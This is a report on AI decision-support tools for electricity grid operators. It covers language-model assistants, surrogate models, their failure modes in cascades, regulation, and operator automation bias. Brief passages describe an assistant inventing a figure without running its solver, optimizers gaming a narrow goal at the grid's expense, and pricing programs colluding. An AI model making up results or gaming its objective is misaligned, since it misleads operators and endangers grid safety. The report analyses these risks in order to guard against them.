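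By June 2026 the tool was running on the laboratory's own computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the obstacles to wider use, including emergencies that never appeared in a model's training and a lack of training data, because confidentiality agreements cover most grid data. EPRI (2026) presented its own alarm assistant, aLLarMa, to utilities in a webinar series that year.

### How a language-model assistant works

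Argonne National Laboratory, also part of the US Energy Department, has built an assistant that runs grid studies on request. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes it as an early prototype and reports tests on standard research grids.

If a user asks which contingencies are most critical on a 118-bus grid, the language model interprets the request and passes it to an agent for contingency analysis. (A second agent handles optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits.) The contingency agent checks a stored record of the session for an existing solution for the intact grid and any changes the user has made since.

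Next, the language model writes a structured instruction that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary code runs that function in pandapower, an open-source power-flow program, which removes each line in turn and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. Other code checks that the calculation converged and the results are complete. If a check fails, the assistant can try another solution method or ask the user to clarify. If the checks pass, the language model ranks the outages and explains the ranking.

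GridMind's instructions forbid it to make up solver results. Kibaek Kim, one of the developers, goes further in *GridMind*, an article on Argonne National Laboratory's website: "All numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools". The GridMind paper supports this for the numbers but not for the recommendations. The solver calculates the overloads and voltages, but the language model weighs them against each other to decide which outage is worst.

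GridMind supports a project within the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to double the productivity of American research and development in a decade. GridMind is therefore a research project, and the funding is not evidence that any control room uses it.

The national laboratory behind SEA-IT has a broader prototype called eGridGPT, which also tests proposed actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses real measurements. If an operator requests a stability study, for example, the assistant can write code to run it. If the study shows cascading outages, the assistant can write more code to test a redispatch or switching action. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) leaves the final decision to the operator because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

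A digital twin can screen out a proposed action that would overload a line, but only if the twin matches the grid. A twin built from the Imperial Irrigation District's 2011 model could not have tested any action against the loss of the Arizona line.

### Correct calculations, wrong answers

Calling a solver prevents arithmetic errors and keeps the language model from guessing power flows. But the solver may still receive the wrong case, the calculation may not answer the operator's question, or the explanation may not match the result. The table shows how each of these failures could occur on the three-line grid, which was carrying 1,000 MW.

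| Error | What the assistant does | What it tells the operator | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong case | Studies the full grid, although line C is out for maintenance | The secure limit is 900 MW | The secure limit is 450 MW |
| Wrong question | Solves the power flow without removing a line | No line is above 76% of its emergency rating | Losing any line would overload another |
| Wrong reading | Mistakes 111% of the emergency rating for 111% of the normal rating | Operators can wait until a line fails | Relays may trip the remaining lines before operators can act |

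In every row, the solver's figures are correct for the case it received. An operator who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

In a sample session in the GridMind paper, the assistant reported that it had solved the 118-bus grid and that demand was 4,242 MW, but the generators were producing only 3,868 MW, a shortfall of 373.6 MW. The paper describes an automatic check that rejects a power imbalance above 0.0001 units, or 0.01 MW at the customary 100 MW per unit. The solution still received a quality score of 7.2 out of 10 and a convergence rating of good.

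The assistant did point out the imbalance and suggest possible causes. A likely cause is that the summary left a generator out of the total, which would mean the solver's result was correct. The session log shows 53 generators, but the paper lists 54 for the same grid, and pandapower stores the system-balancing generator separately from the others.

The session also showed the most heavily loaded line at 3.97% of its thermal limit, and the assistant concluded that the grid was lightly loaded. In a separate test on the same grid, most models found a contingency that loaded a line to 137%. The two calculations probably used different line ratings. When a line trips, another line can take on at most all of its flow, so if the lines had similar ratings, the highest loading could rise from 4% to only about 8%. The original data for this test grid include no line limits, and simulation packages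 often substitute very high placeholder values. A new user might accept the assistant's reassuring explanation, although an experienced operator would distrust a loading of 4% on a real grid.

### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six language models from 2025. All six solved the optimal power flow problem on the 118-bus grid every time. The researchers timed five runs per model. If the success rate comes from those same runs, it is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that failed one time in three would still have a 13% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

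The contingency test asked for the five most critical lines and the worst overload.

| Models | Critical lines, by number | Worst loading | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, o4-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 6, 7, 0, 171, 49 | 137% | 25 to 93 seconds |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7, 0, 171, 49, 9 | 165% | 25 seconds |

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress that the other five models missed, although all six had access to the same solver. They had no reference answer, but they could have calculated one. The grid has 186 lines and transformers, so at 10 milliseconds per case a conventional program could test the loss of each one in about two seconds. The results would show whether GPT-5 Mini's 165% figure was a false alarm or the other five models missed the worst overload.

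The response times are also long for an emergency. The slowest answer would have taken all of the roughly 90 seconds operators had in 2011 to decide how to save the Ramon transformer. Newer models may be faster, but a real regional grid has far more than 118 buses.

Later tests come closer to checking whether an assistant answers the right question. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) introduces PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 requests on 39 grid networks. Each request comes with a working pandapower program and the correct numerical answer, so a test can catch code that runs without errors but calculates the wrong quantity.

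*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a different system with a similar name, which assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. It forces the language model to use a solver and then checks the written answer against the solver's results. It still failed 7 of 56 test scenarios. Engineers have time to correct such mistakes in a connection study but not during a cascade.

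*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to help when utilities deliberately switch off lines in dangerous weather to reduce wildfire risk. The model suggests which further lines to open, in a format that conventional software can check before anyone acts. The check can reject a harmful plan, but it can't find a better one that the model didn't propose.

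EPRI tested language models' knowledge of the power industry without giving them a solver. Its benchmark has more than 2,100 questions from 94 experts on 35 topics, according to the American Public Power Association. In EPRI's results (2026), leading models answered about 83 to 86% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when the models had to write their own answers, and the best models scored only 46 to 71% on expert-level questions. If each multiple-choice question had four options, lucky guesses would explain only about five points of that drop.

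These scores are for models from late 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The gap between the two formats matters more than the exact scores, because an operator in an emergency has no list of answers to choose from. In its EPRI Journal, the institute advises utilities to start with uses where mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, such as summarising documents, and to keep human review for work that affects reliability.

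### What North American rules require

NERC's mandatory standards set requirements for the operator's work and largely leave the choice of software to the company. A real-time assessment must cover present conditions and those that would follow possible contingencies. It must use real-time data and account for demand, generation, outages, equipment ratings and the known status of relays and remedial action schemes. A company may use its own tools or an outside service.

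A transmission operator could therefore use a surrogate model or a language-model assistant for part of the assessment, but would still have to meet the 30-minute requirement even if the tool stopped working.

A separate NERC standard on monitoring and analysis, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to set quality criteria for their data and analysis, show that quality to the people on shift, and deal with problems that affect the assessment. A surrogate such as GENCO, which gives no warning when its results are poor, would therefore need an independent check.

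The same standard requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm processor fails, as FirstEnergy's did unnoticed in 2003. But if an AI tool left an important alarm out of its summary, the monitor would not alert operators because the alarm processor would still be working. Operators would need to keep the original alarm list in view.

Transmission operators must also tell their reliability coordinator, and any neighbours they know to be affected, when they unexpectedly lose monitoring or assessment tools for 30 minutes or more. The current rule would only just cover the Western Area Power Administration's unreported loss of its contingency analysis in 2011. If a tool failed ten minutes before a cascade, the rule would not require operators to report it before the cascade began.

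NERC's 2024 white paper advises companies to give the operator the final say over AI recommendations. This advice is guidance, so a company would not break a standard just by ignoring it.

The rules fit closed-loop control less well. Reliability coordinators must review a new remedial action scheme before it enters service, a safeguard the S Line scheme did not have in 2011. NERC defines these schemes as detecting "predetermined" conditions and automatically taking corrective action. A relay that opens a line above 289 MW clearly meets that definition, but a learned controller that chooses among thousands of actions fits it poorly, because nobody can list in advance every condition in which it would act. Reviewers could test the controller in many simulations but could not work out its behaviour from a short list of settings.

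### Cybersecurity and changing models

Cybersecurity rules limit where an assistant can run. Kroposki says that NERC's critical infrastructure standards do not currently allow cloud services, which is why the national laboratory designed eGridGPT to run on a utility's own computers. CAISO's Genie does run in OATI's data centres, but those already held CAISO's outage data, and Genie is used to review outage requests, not to control equipment.

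A company that must host its own assistant needs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded. Using one may reduce accuracy only slightly, since open-weight models scored about 81% on multiple-choice questions in EPRI's tests, only a few points below the leading models.

Hosting the model also gives the company control over when it changes. NERC's change-management standard, CIP-010, requires companies to keep a record of the software on important control systems and authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change a tool's behaviour without altering anything in that record. This is plausible, since the record covers things like software versions and security patches, not the answers a program gives. A utility could guard against this by locking the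 model version and repeating a standard set of grid questions after every update.

FERC approved two sets of relevant NERC standards in early 2026, though neither is specifically about AI. A February notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers revised standards on the data that reliability coordinators and transmission operators obtain from other companies. An AI tool would depend on this data too. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers 11 cybersecurity standards that let companies use virtualisation, in which separate systems share one physical computer. Virtualisation could make it easier to run an assistant on local hardware, but allowing it does not amount to permission to use a public cloud.

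The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also published four principles for using AI in industrial control systems. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) lists understanding AI and considering its use as two of them. A grid company can use the principles to plan a trial, but they do not specify how accurate a contingency screen must be.

### What the EU AI Act will require

Under Annex III of the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

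Whether a control-room tool counts as a safety component is not always clear. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A controller that sheds load to prevent a collapse would probably qualify, while a program that forecasts market prices probably would not. An assistant that recommends redispatch is harder to classify, because it does not act directly but an operator who follows a bad recommendation could black out a city.

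The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a later assessment. A developer might claim this exemption for an alarm summary, but the claim would be hard to justify if operators relied on the summary to decide which alarms to read.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. The developer must also design it so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. When a system gives recommendations, the Act specifically requires developers to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. Grid companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. In a control room, those people would also need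 enough time to reject a recommendation before the next relay trips.

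## Why might an AI tool fail just as a cascade begins?

An AI tool can work well for years and then fail in the first minute of a cascade, because the cascade changes the conditions the tool depends on. Currents can exceed what the meters can measure, and the network soon looks unlike anything in the training data. Small errors that were harmless on ordinary days start to matter because equipment is close to its limits.

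### Measurements that go off the scale

In 2011, the meters on the Coachella Valley transformers went off scale within seconds of the first fault because the load exceeded the range of the remote terminal units, which send a substation's readings to SCADA. The same happened at the Ramon transformer before it tripped.

When a load exceeds a meter's range, the meter may keep sending its maximum reading, which looks like a steady load. Suppose a line is carrying 500 megawatts (MW), its meter stops at 420 MW, and its very inverse relay starts timing at 400 MW. A tool using this reading would calculate that the relay will trip after 270 seconds, but at the true load it trips after 54 seconds. The tool might then recommend shedding load by hand, which takes about two minutes, too long to prevent the trip.

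A simple remedy is to treat a reading at the top of the scale as a minimum for the true value. The tool would then report that the relay will trip within 270 seconds, perhaps much sooner. This doesn't help with readings that are wrong but within the normal range.

NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes such a case. A grid company received data from other companies through two groups of servers. When the main group appeared faulty, the state estimator switched to the backup. The backup's database had become corrupted and no longer matched values to the right equipment. Hundreds of devices seemed to change position at once, and the estimator stopped producing valid results. The company asked its reliability coordinator to monitor contingencies and used line outage distribution factors for its own assessment. NERC recommended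 a display that highlights differences between data sources, and practice in cutting off a corrupted feed.

That estimator at least failed visibly, as did the one described in NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015), which failed to solve for 37 minutes and left operators without real-time contingency analysis (RTCA). A neural network gives no such warning. It performs the same fixed calculation on any numbers it receives, so corrupted data could produce a complete and plausible set of flows. Attackers could exploit this. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) notes that false data can lead a control room to make wrong decisions and start a cascade.

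### A wrong model of the network

Investigators of the 2011 blackout found that two models of the western grid used different impedances for the Coachella Valley transformers. The value was 0.1 in the planning model and 0.05 in the real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) model, both as ratios to a standard value. This difference changed the calculated loading on the transformers by about 16%. The investigators had not compared all the other values in the models, so they questioned those too.

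Doubling the transformer's impedance reduces the flow by less than half, because the transformer is only one part of a longer path. If the rest of the path had a reactance of 0.26, for example, the total would be 0.31 in one model and 0.36 in the other, a difference of 16%. Even so, the error was much larger than the margin that day, when the load on the transformers was only about three percentage points above their relay setting.

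A surrogate trained on simulations with the wrong impedance would learn the same error, and testing it against the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

In the three-line grid, such an error can hide a danger. Suppose the grid carries 1,000 MW, but the tool's model includes a fourth line, with a reactance of 0.73, that a neighbouring company has taken out of service. The tool calculates flows from generation and demand, so it spreads the 1,000 MW over four lines when only three are in service.

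| Line lost | Lines most at risk | Flow according to the tool | True flow | Emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 440 MW | 500 MW | 450 MW |
| B | A | 611 MW | 667 MW | 660 MW |
| C | A | 611 MW | 667 MW | 660 MW |

The tool's figure for the loss of line A is 12% too low. The tool classifies the grid as secure, although losing any one of the three lines would overload another.

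The best remedy is to compare the model with meter readings from the grid before anything fails. With every line in service, the faulty model calculates a flow of 468 MW on line A, but the line's meter reads 500 MW. An automatic comparison could alert operators to that gap while they still have time to find the cause.

Engineers in the western United States learned the value of such comparisons after a blackout in August 1996. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, found that its models could not predict the voltage changes that had led to the blackout. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the regional council, WECC, then required power plants to test their performance and update the results every five years. In 1999, Bonneville began using phasor measurement units to record how generators responded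 to real disturbances.

NERC later made some comparisons mandatory. *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1* required planners to compare their power-flow model with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. A check every two years could catch a wrong impedance, but not a line that a neighbouring operator had opened that morning. The standard also let planners use a state estimator's result to represent the real grid, even though it may contain the same wrong impedance.

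In an April 2025 report, NERC found that some generator models used in planning do not match how the generators behave, partly because companies do not always check the models against data from commissioning tests or disturbances. MRO, a regional reliability body, cites the report in its article *Inverter Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*.

### Conditions outside the training data

Grid companies have years of data from normal operation but little from large cascades. Each loss of equipment changes the network, and two long cascades are unlikely to change it in the same sequence. In the 2011 Southwest blackout, the region lost more than a dozen lines and transformers before Path 44, the transmission link into San Diego from the north, disconnected. Developers can add simulated cascades to the training data, but the simulations leave out many of the relays and automatic schemes that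 affect how a real cascade unfolds.

A model trained only on the intact grid can make large errors after a single outage. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, found that such models' errors grew by 10 to 100 times when a line went out of service. This happened even to a graph neural network that received the new layout as an input. It had learned how power flows in only one network, so receiving the new layout was not enough for it to predict how the flows would change.

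They propose correcting the model's output after each change. A conventional solver first works through a few hundred cases on the altered network, and the program calculates the mean μ and covariance S of the results. (The covariance describes how much each quantity varies and which ones vary together.) The surrogate produces a standardised output z, which the program converts into voltages, angles and generator outputs:

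ŷ = μ + S^(1/2) z

On grids of 30 to 300 buses, this reduced the overall error by a factor of 6 to 28. The method is useful for studying thousands of demand levels on one altered network. It is much less useful for finding the next dangerous outage, because each possible outage creates another altered network. A solver can test each of those networks with a single run, while this method would first need a few hundred runs for each.

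Adding more outages to the training data does not reliably help either. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three graph neural networks on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on an unfamiliar 500-bus grid. Adding two random outages to each training case improved one model but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the altered grids could not have operated. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines worked better, and cut one model's error by up to 55%. Training on several small grids was no better than training on the best single one, and the resulting models still performed worse than models trained on the 500-bus grid itself.

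In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025) found severe weaknesses on unfamiliar grids in every design they tested, although they studied local distribution grids, not transmission grids. A grid company would normally train a model on its own network, so this test was harder than what most tools would face on an ordinary day. But a network that has lost a dozen elements is also unfamiliar to a model trained on the intact one.

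### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The further s is from zero, the more certain the answer appears. Nothing in the formula measures whether the input resembles the training data.

Suppose a classifier has learned from past overloads that the three-line grid is safer at lower transfers, and calculates s = (900 − T) / 50, where T is the transfer in megawatts. It gives an 88% probability that the grid is secure at 800 MW, 98% at 700 MW, and more than 99.999% at 300 MW. But lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage, as they did in Spain in 2025. If the training data included no blackouts of that kind, the classifier would be most confident at low transfers, where the main danger is high voltage, which it was never trained to detect.

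Some methods handle unfamiliar cases better. A Gaussian process, for example, can give a wider uncertainty range when no known case is close. But it measures similarity only from its inputs, so if those leave out relay settings, it may treat two grids that would behave very differently as identical.

### A goal that is too narrow

A program that chooses actions can improve the measure it was designed for while making the grid less safe. Suppose the three-line grid is carrying 1,000 MW when line A trips, leaving 500 MW on each of B and C. A program designed to reduce the flow on B uses an electronic device to raise B's reactance from 0.2 to 0.25. This cuts B's flow to 444 MW but raises C's to 556 MW.

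| Possible goal | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Overload on B | 50 MW | None |
| Number of overloaded lines | 2 | 1 |
| Total overload | 100 MW | 106 MW |
| Heaviest loading, as a share of emergency rating | 111% | 123% |

A program that used either of the first two goals would count this as a success, even though C would probably trip sooner and leave B carrying all 1,000 MW. The S Line scheme had the same flaw in 2011, when it tripped generators to protect equipment in the irrigation district and pushed more current onto Path 44.

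Developers can reduce this risk by scoring the whole network, including neighbours' equipment, and by testing whether the grid would be N-1 secure after the action. They also have to decide how strictly to enforce each limit. If breaking a limit only carries a penalty, the program will break it whenever the alternatives score worse. For example, if the penalty is 10 points per megawatt of overload and 50 per megawatt of load shedding, the program will leave the overload in place rather than shed load.

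*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither penalties nor written instructions to a language model are hard constraints, which exclude every plan that breaks them. It adds that physical limits must hold throughout a plan, not only at the end. A series of switching steps can overload a line halfway through and still finish in a secure state.

### Several tools acting at once

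Neighbouring control rooms often watch the same lines. If their AI tools fail independently and each misses 1% of dangerous cases, both will miss only one dangerous case in 10,000. But if both control rooms use the same software, trained on the same data, both tools may miss the same 1%, and the second control room then provides much less protection than it seems to.

Tools can also overcorrect. Suppose the flow on a shared line is 100 MW above its target, and two control rooms each use a tool that shifts enough generation to remove the whole excess. If they act at the same moment, the flow drops to 100 MW below the target. If both then correct that, it rises to 100 MW above again. With n tools that each correct a fraction g of the error, every round multiplies the error by

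1 − ng

If three tools each correct the full error in the flow, the error is multiplied by −2 each round, so it doubles in size and reverses direction. Two tools that each correct half the error remove it in one round, but designers can set that share only if they know how many tools will act.

There is little evidence that AI tools would behave this way on a real grid. Darius and colleagues describe how automated traders in an electricity market might copy one another. Some buy because of a favourable forecast, others buy because the price is rising, and news of the rise attracts more buyers. In another scenario, pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The researchers based these scenarios on earlier research, much of it on financial markets, and did not observe them on a grid. Unstable prices could still affect operators, because prices influence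 which generators run and therefore where power flows.

In an assistant made of several agents, a minor error by one agent can also spread as others build on its output, as Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. For example, one agent's mistake about which lines are in service could mislead every agent that relies on its list.

Harmful interactions between simpler automatic systems are well documented. In 2011, three automatic schemes acted within half a minute in southern California. One tripped a 128 MW gas turbine less than a second after the El Centro–Pilot Knob line opened. This did not add to the load on Path 44, but only because the turbine was on the other side of it. Another, the S Line scheme, helped to trigger the third, the San Onofre scheme. Companies that introduce AI tools could avoid some harmful interactions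 by giving only one tool control of each device, sharing planned actions before carrying them out, and simulating the tools together.

### Checking recommendations with a power-flow solver

The most useful general safeguard is to run every recommendation through a conventional power-flow solver before an operator sees it. This can catch errors made by a surrogate and figures made up by a language model. In one test of *Grid-Mind*, the assistant for connection studies, a user asked how much demand a bus could support. The language model answered about 127 MW without running the solver, but the correct limit was 3.9 MW. The developers now send such questions straight to the solver, and a second program scans answers for figures that did not come from a calculation.

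The check takes seconds if it covers only the immediate effect of an action and the few hundred most worrying contingencies afterwards. Testing a full list of 10,000 contingencies could take longer than the Coachella Valley transformers stayed in service. The solver may also fail to find a solution for a badly damaged grid, and the tool must not treat that failure as a pass.

Above all, a solver that uses the same wrong model repeats the error. In the three-line example, it would also report 440 MW on line B, making the wrong answer look more reliable. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on such assistants, notes that this kind of check establishes validity only "for the specified model and data". An independent check needs a different source of information, such as the reliability coordinator's model or the meters on the lines. In 2011, even a simple comparison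 of the planning and RTCA models would have revealed the discrepancy over the transformers.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and declining to answer

A tool can also measure how far the present conditions are from its training data. Checking each reading separately is not enough, because ordinary readings can form an extraordinary combination. Suppose lines B and C usually carry about 250 MW each, with a standard deviation of 50 MW, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.98. A standard measure of distance for the pair is

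d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

where u and v are the number of standard deviations by which B and C differ from their averages. If both lines carry 300 MW, d is about 1, which is unremarkable. If B carries 300 MW and C carries 200, d is 10, although each reading is still only one standard deviation from its average. Something on the network has probably changed.

This test can catch many meter faults and unfamiliar networks, but it would miss the imaginary fourth line, because a transfer of 1,000 MW is ordinary. It also can't detect a goal that is too narrow.

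The tool must then act on the warning. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which calls for developers to define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. A self-driving car can often pull over, but a power grid has no equivalent because the power keeps flowing while the operators work out what to do.

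Declining to answer is still better than giving a confident wrong answer, but in a cascade like the one in 2011, a cautious tool might decline for most of the 11 minutes, when operators needed help most. The company therefore needs a fallback that is ready immediately, such as conventional RTCA and a written procedure for shedding load. The reliability coordinator can also help if its own tools are working. During the 37-minute failure that NERC described, the coordinator's state estimator kept solving.

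### Hard limits and trial operation

Hard limits can prevent some dangerous actions regardless of why the AI tool chose them. Software outside the tool could, for example, block any plan that trips a generator or shifts more than a set amount of power at once. These limits don't depend on a network model, so they still work when the model is wrong. Limits on predicted line flows do depend on the model, and would have allowed the 440 MW case.

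A fixed limit can also block the right action. If a company had barred its tool from recommending more than 100 MW of load shedding, the tool could not have suggested the roughly 270 MW that San Diego might have needed to shed in 2011. Designers can only include limits they know about. CAISO had no alarm for the 8,000-amp trigger at San Onofre, so it might not have given that figure to an AI tool.

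Before relying on a tool, a company can run it for months without any authority and compare its recommendations with what operators did and what happened next. This should expose frequent problems, such as faulty data feeds or a model that disagrees with the meters. It is much weaker evidence about cascades. The utility whose cascades Dobson counted recorded about 500 a year, of which only two or three reached ten stages. To show with 95% confidence that a tool fails in fewer than 10% of such long cascades, the company would need to see it handle

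n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 29

of them without a single failure. That would take about 12 years, and the network and the software would both change in that time. Companies therefore also need to test the tool on simulated and past emergencies, including ones with missing data and wrong models.

Dai and colleagues propose giving a system more autonomy only when every safety requirement has a measurable warning sign, a planned response and a named person responsible for handling problems. In a control room, the warning sign could be an off-scale meter, and the planned response could be for the tool to stop making recommendations about the affected equipment and alert the shift supervisor. A trial in which the tool has no authority can test whether that alert works. It reveals less about how operators would respond to a wrong recommendation, because they have no reason to follow the tool's advice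 during the trial.

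## Would operators catch a wrong recommendation?

An operator who reviews every recommendation may be the last safeguard against an AI tool's errors. Few researchers have tested how well grid operators catch these errors, so much of the evidence comes from simulated process control, aviation and medicine.

### What grid operators did with AI advice

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for measuring how a machine-learning assistant affects an operator's speed, decisions, workload and trust during contingency analysis. The researchers tried it with one experienced participant in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

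The participant had to clear violations in seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid. He worked on each scenario both with and without ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend actions. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, including the hardest. In one of the other three, he repeated a solution he remembered.

The tool may have helped in a scenario involving the loss of a transformer. The participant's score measured how much he changed the grid to solve the problem, so lower was better. He scored 182 with the tool and 369 without it, but his time rose from 468 seconds to 918, which is longer than the entire 2011 cascade. Practice probably explains part of the better score, since he had already seen the scenario, and a rerun without the tool gave a score of 285 in only 150 seconds.

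Even when the tool helped, he trusted it less than the written procedures. The tool identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and it recommended load shedding too often, in scenarios he solved without it. His main problem was therefore disuse, or ignoring a tool that might have helped. This was one person's reaction to an unfamiliar prototype, and operators might scrutinize a tool much less after it had been right for years.

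The participant's own judgement was also fallible. In another scenario, he found a plan that cleared every violation in the study software. When he carried it out on the console that represented the real grid, he left out a step, confident that the rest would be enough, and violations remained.

TenneT tested GridOptions, its switching tool, with all eight senior operators who use it. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight completed a guided exercise with 11 steps, four of them with some help. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated its workload at zero out of 100, but the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent results in the exercise.

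The TenneT study measured whether operators could use the software and liked it. It did not include any poor recommendations, so it can't show whether operators would have caught one. In the recorded sessions, operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open a drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. That was harmless in the test, but an operator with this habit could miss an unexpected change to a familiar plan.

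The study was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official progress report for the year to September 2025, says the project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. It describes plans to measure operators' trust and workload but gives no results on how often they catch bad advice. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the project has released its grid assistant, AINETUS, as open-source software. Other researchers could therefore use it to test how often operators catch bad advice.

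Grid companies are divided on whether they would notice an error. In NERC's 2024 survey, 53% of respondents agreed that they would know when an AI tool gave a bad answer, which is about 25 of the 47 respondents if all of them answered the question. These answers measure confidence, and a person who misses an error may be just as confident as one who catches it.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias can lead operators to overlook a problem because the tool raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. It can also lead them to act on wrong advice, for example by carrying out a harmful redispatch that the tool recommended.

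*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, an automated aid named the fault and suggested how to deal with it. When the aid named the wrong fault, 21% of participants in one experiment and 75% in the other followed its advice.

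Most of these participants had not fully checked the diagnosis. Checking was fairly easy, at least in the version of the simulation Manzey and colleagues used for their own experiments, where two to four readings were enough for most faults. A grid operator checking a redispatch might have to run a power flow and hundreds of contingencies.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that people may follow wrong advice because they don't look at the contrary information, because they see it and dismiss it, or because they look at it without taking it in. All three could happen in the three-line grid with the imaginary fourth line, where the tool calculates 468 megawatts (MW) on line A but the meter reads 500. One operator might never open the meter display, another might assume that the meter has drifted, and a third might read "500" while thinking about something else. Adding the meter reading to the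 tool's display would help only the first operator.

Pilots have dismissed or missed contrary signals too. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Either aid improved decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

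The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response, which suggests that showing information is safer than recommending an action. But Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their experiment with 56 engineering students. Automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also listed the right actions, or carried them out once the student approved. So a wrong diagnosis can mislead an operator even if the tool doesn't recommend an action.

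### Approval as a habit

A tool that is nearly always right gives operators little reason to keep checking it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. More accurate software makes fewer errors, but people are less likely to notice the ones that remain.

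The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In a control room, correcting a recommendation could take much more work than accepting it. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a dispatcher who can accept a recommendation, ask for more information, or look for another action, possibly with manual power-flow simulations. Accepting is by far the quickest option, especially if the tool presents its advice as a yes-or-no question, as SEA-IT does.

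An experiment with radiologists shows that serious errors can quickly follow a short run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
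|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The comparison with grid operators is loose, because a radiologist judges a single image while an operator can compare meters, simulations and reports from neighbours. However, the operator may have only a minute or two to make those checks.

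Some researchers have found much weaker automation bias among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected four studies that found no automation bias, and all four used experts on realistic tasks. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. Grid operators know their network and have much at stake, so they would probably catch more errors than the students in the space-capsule experiments. But the mammogram results are a reason not to assume they would catch nearly all errors.

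### Losing track of the grid

An operator who redispatches generation by hand has to work out which lines are loaded, which generators are available and what could fail next. If a tool does this work every day, the operator may approve good plans without understanding the state of the grid as well. This becomes dangerous when the tool stops working or gives no recommendation, and the operator has to take over during an emergency.

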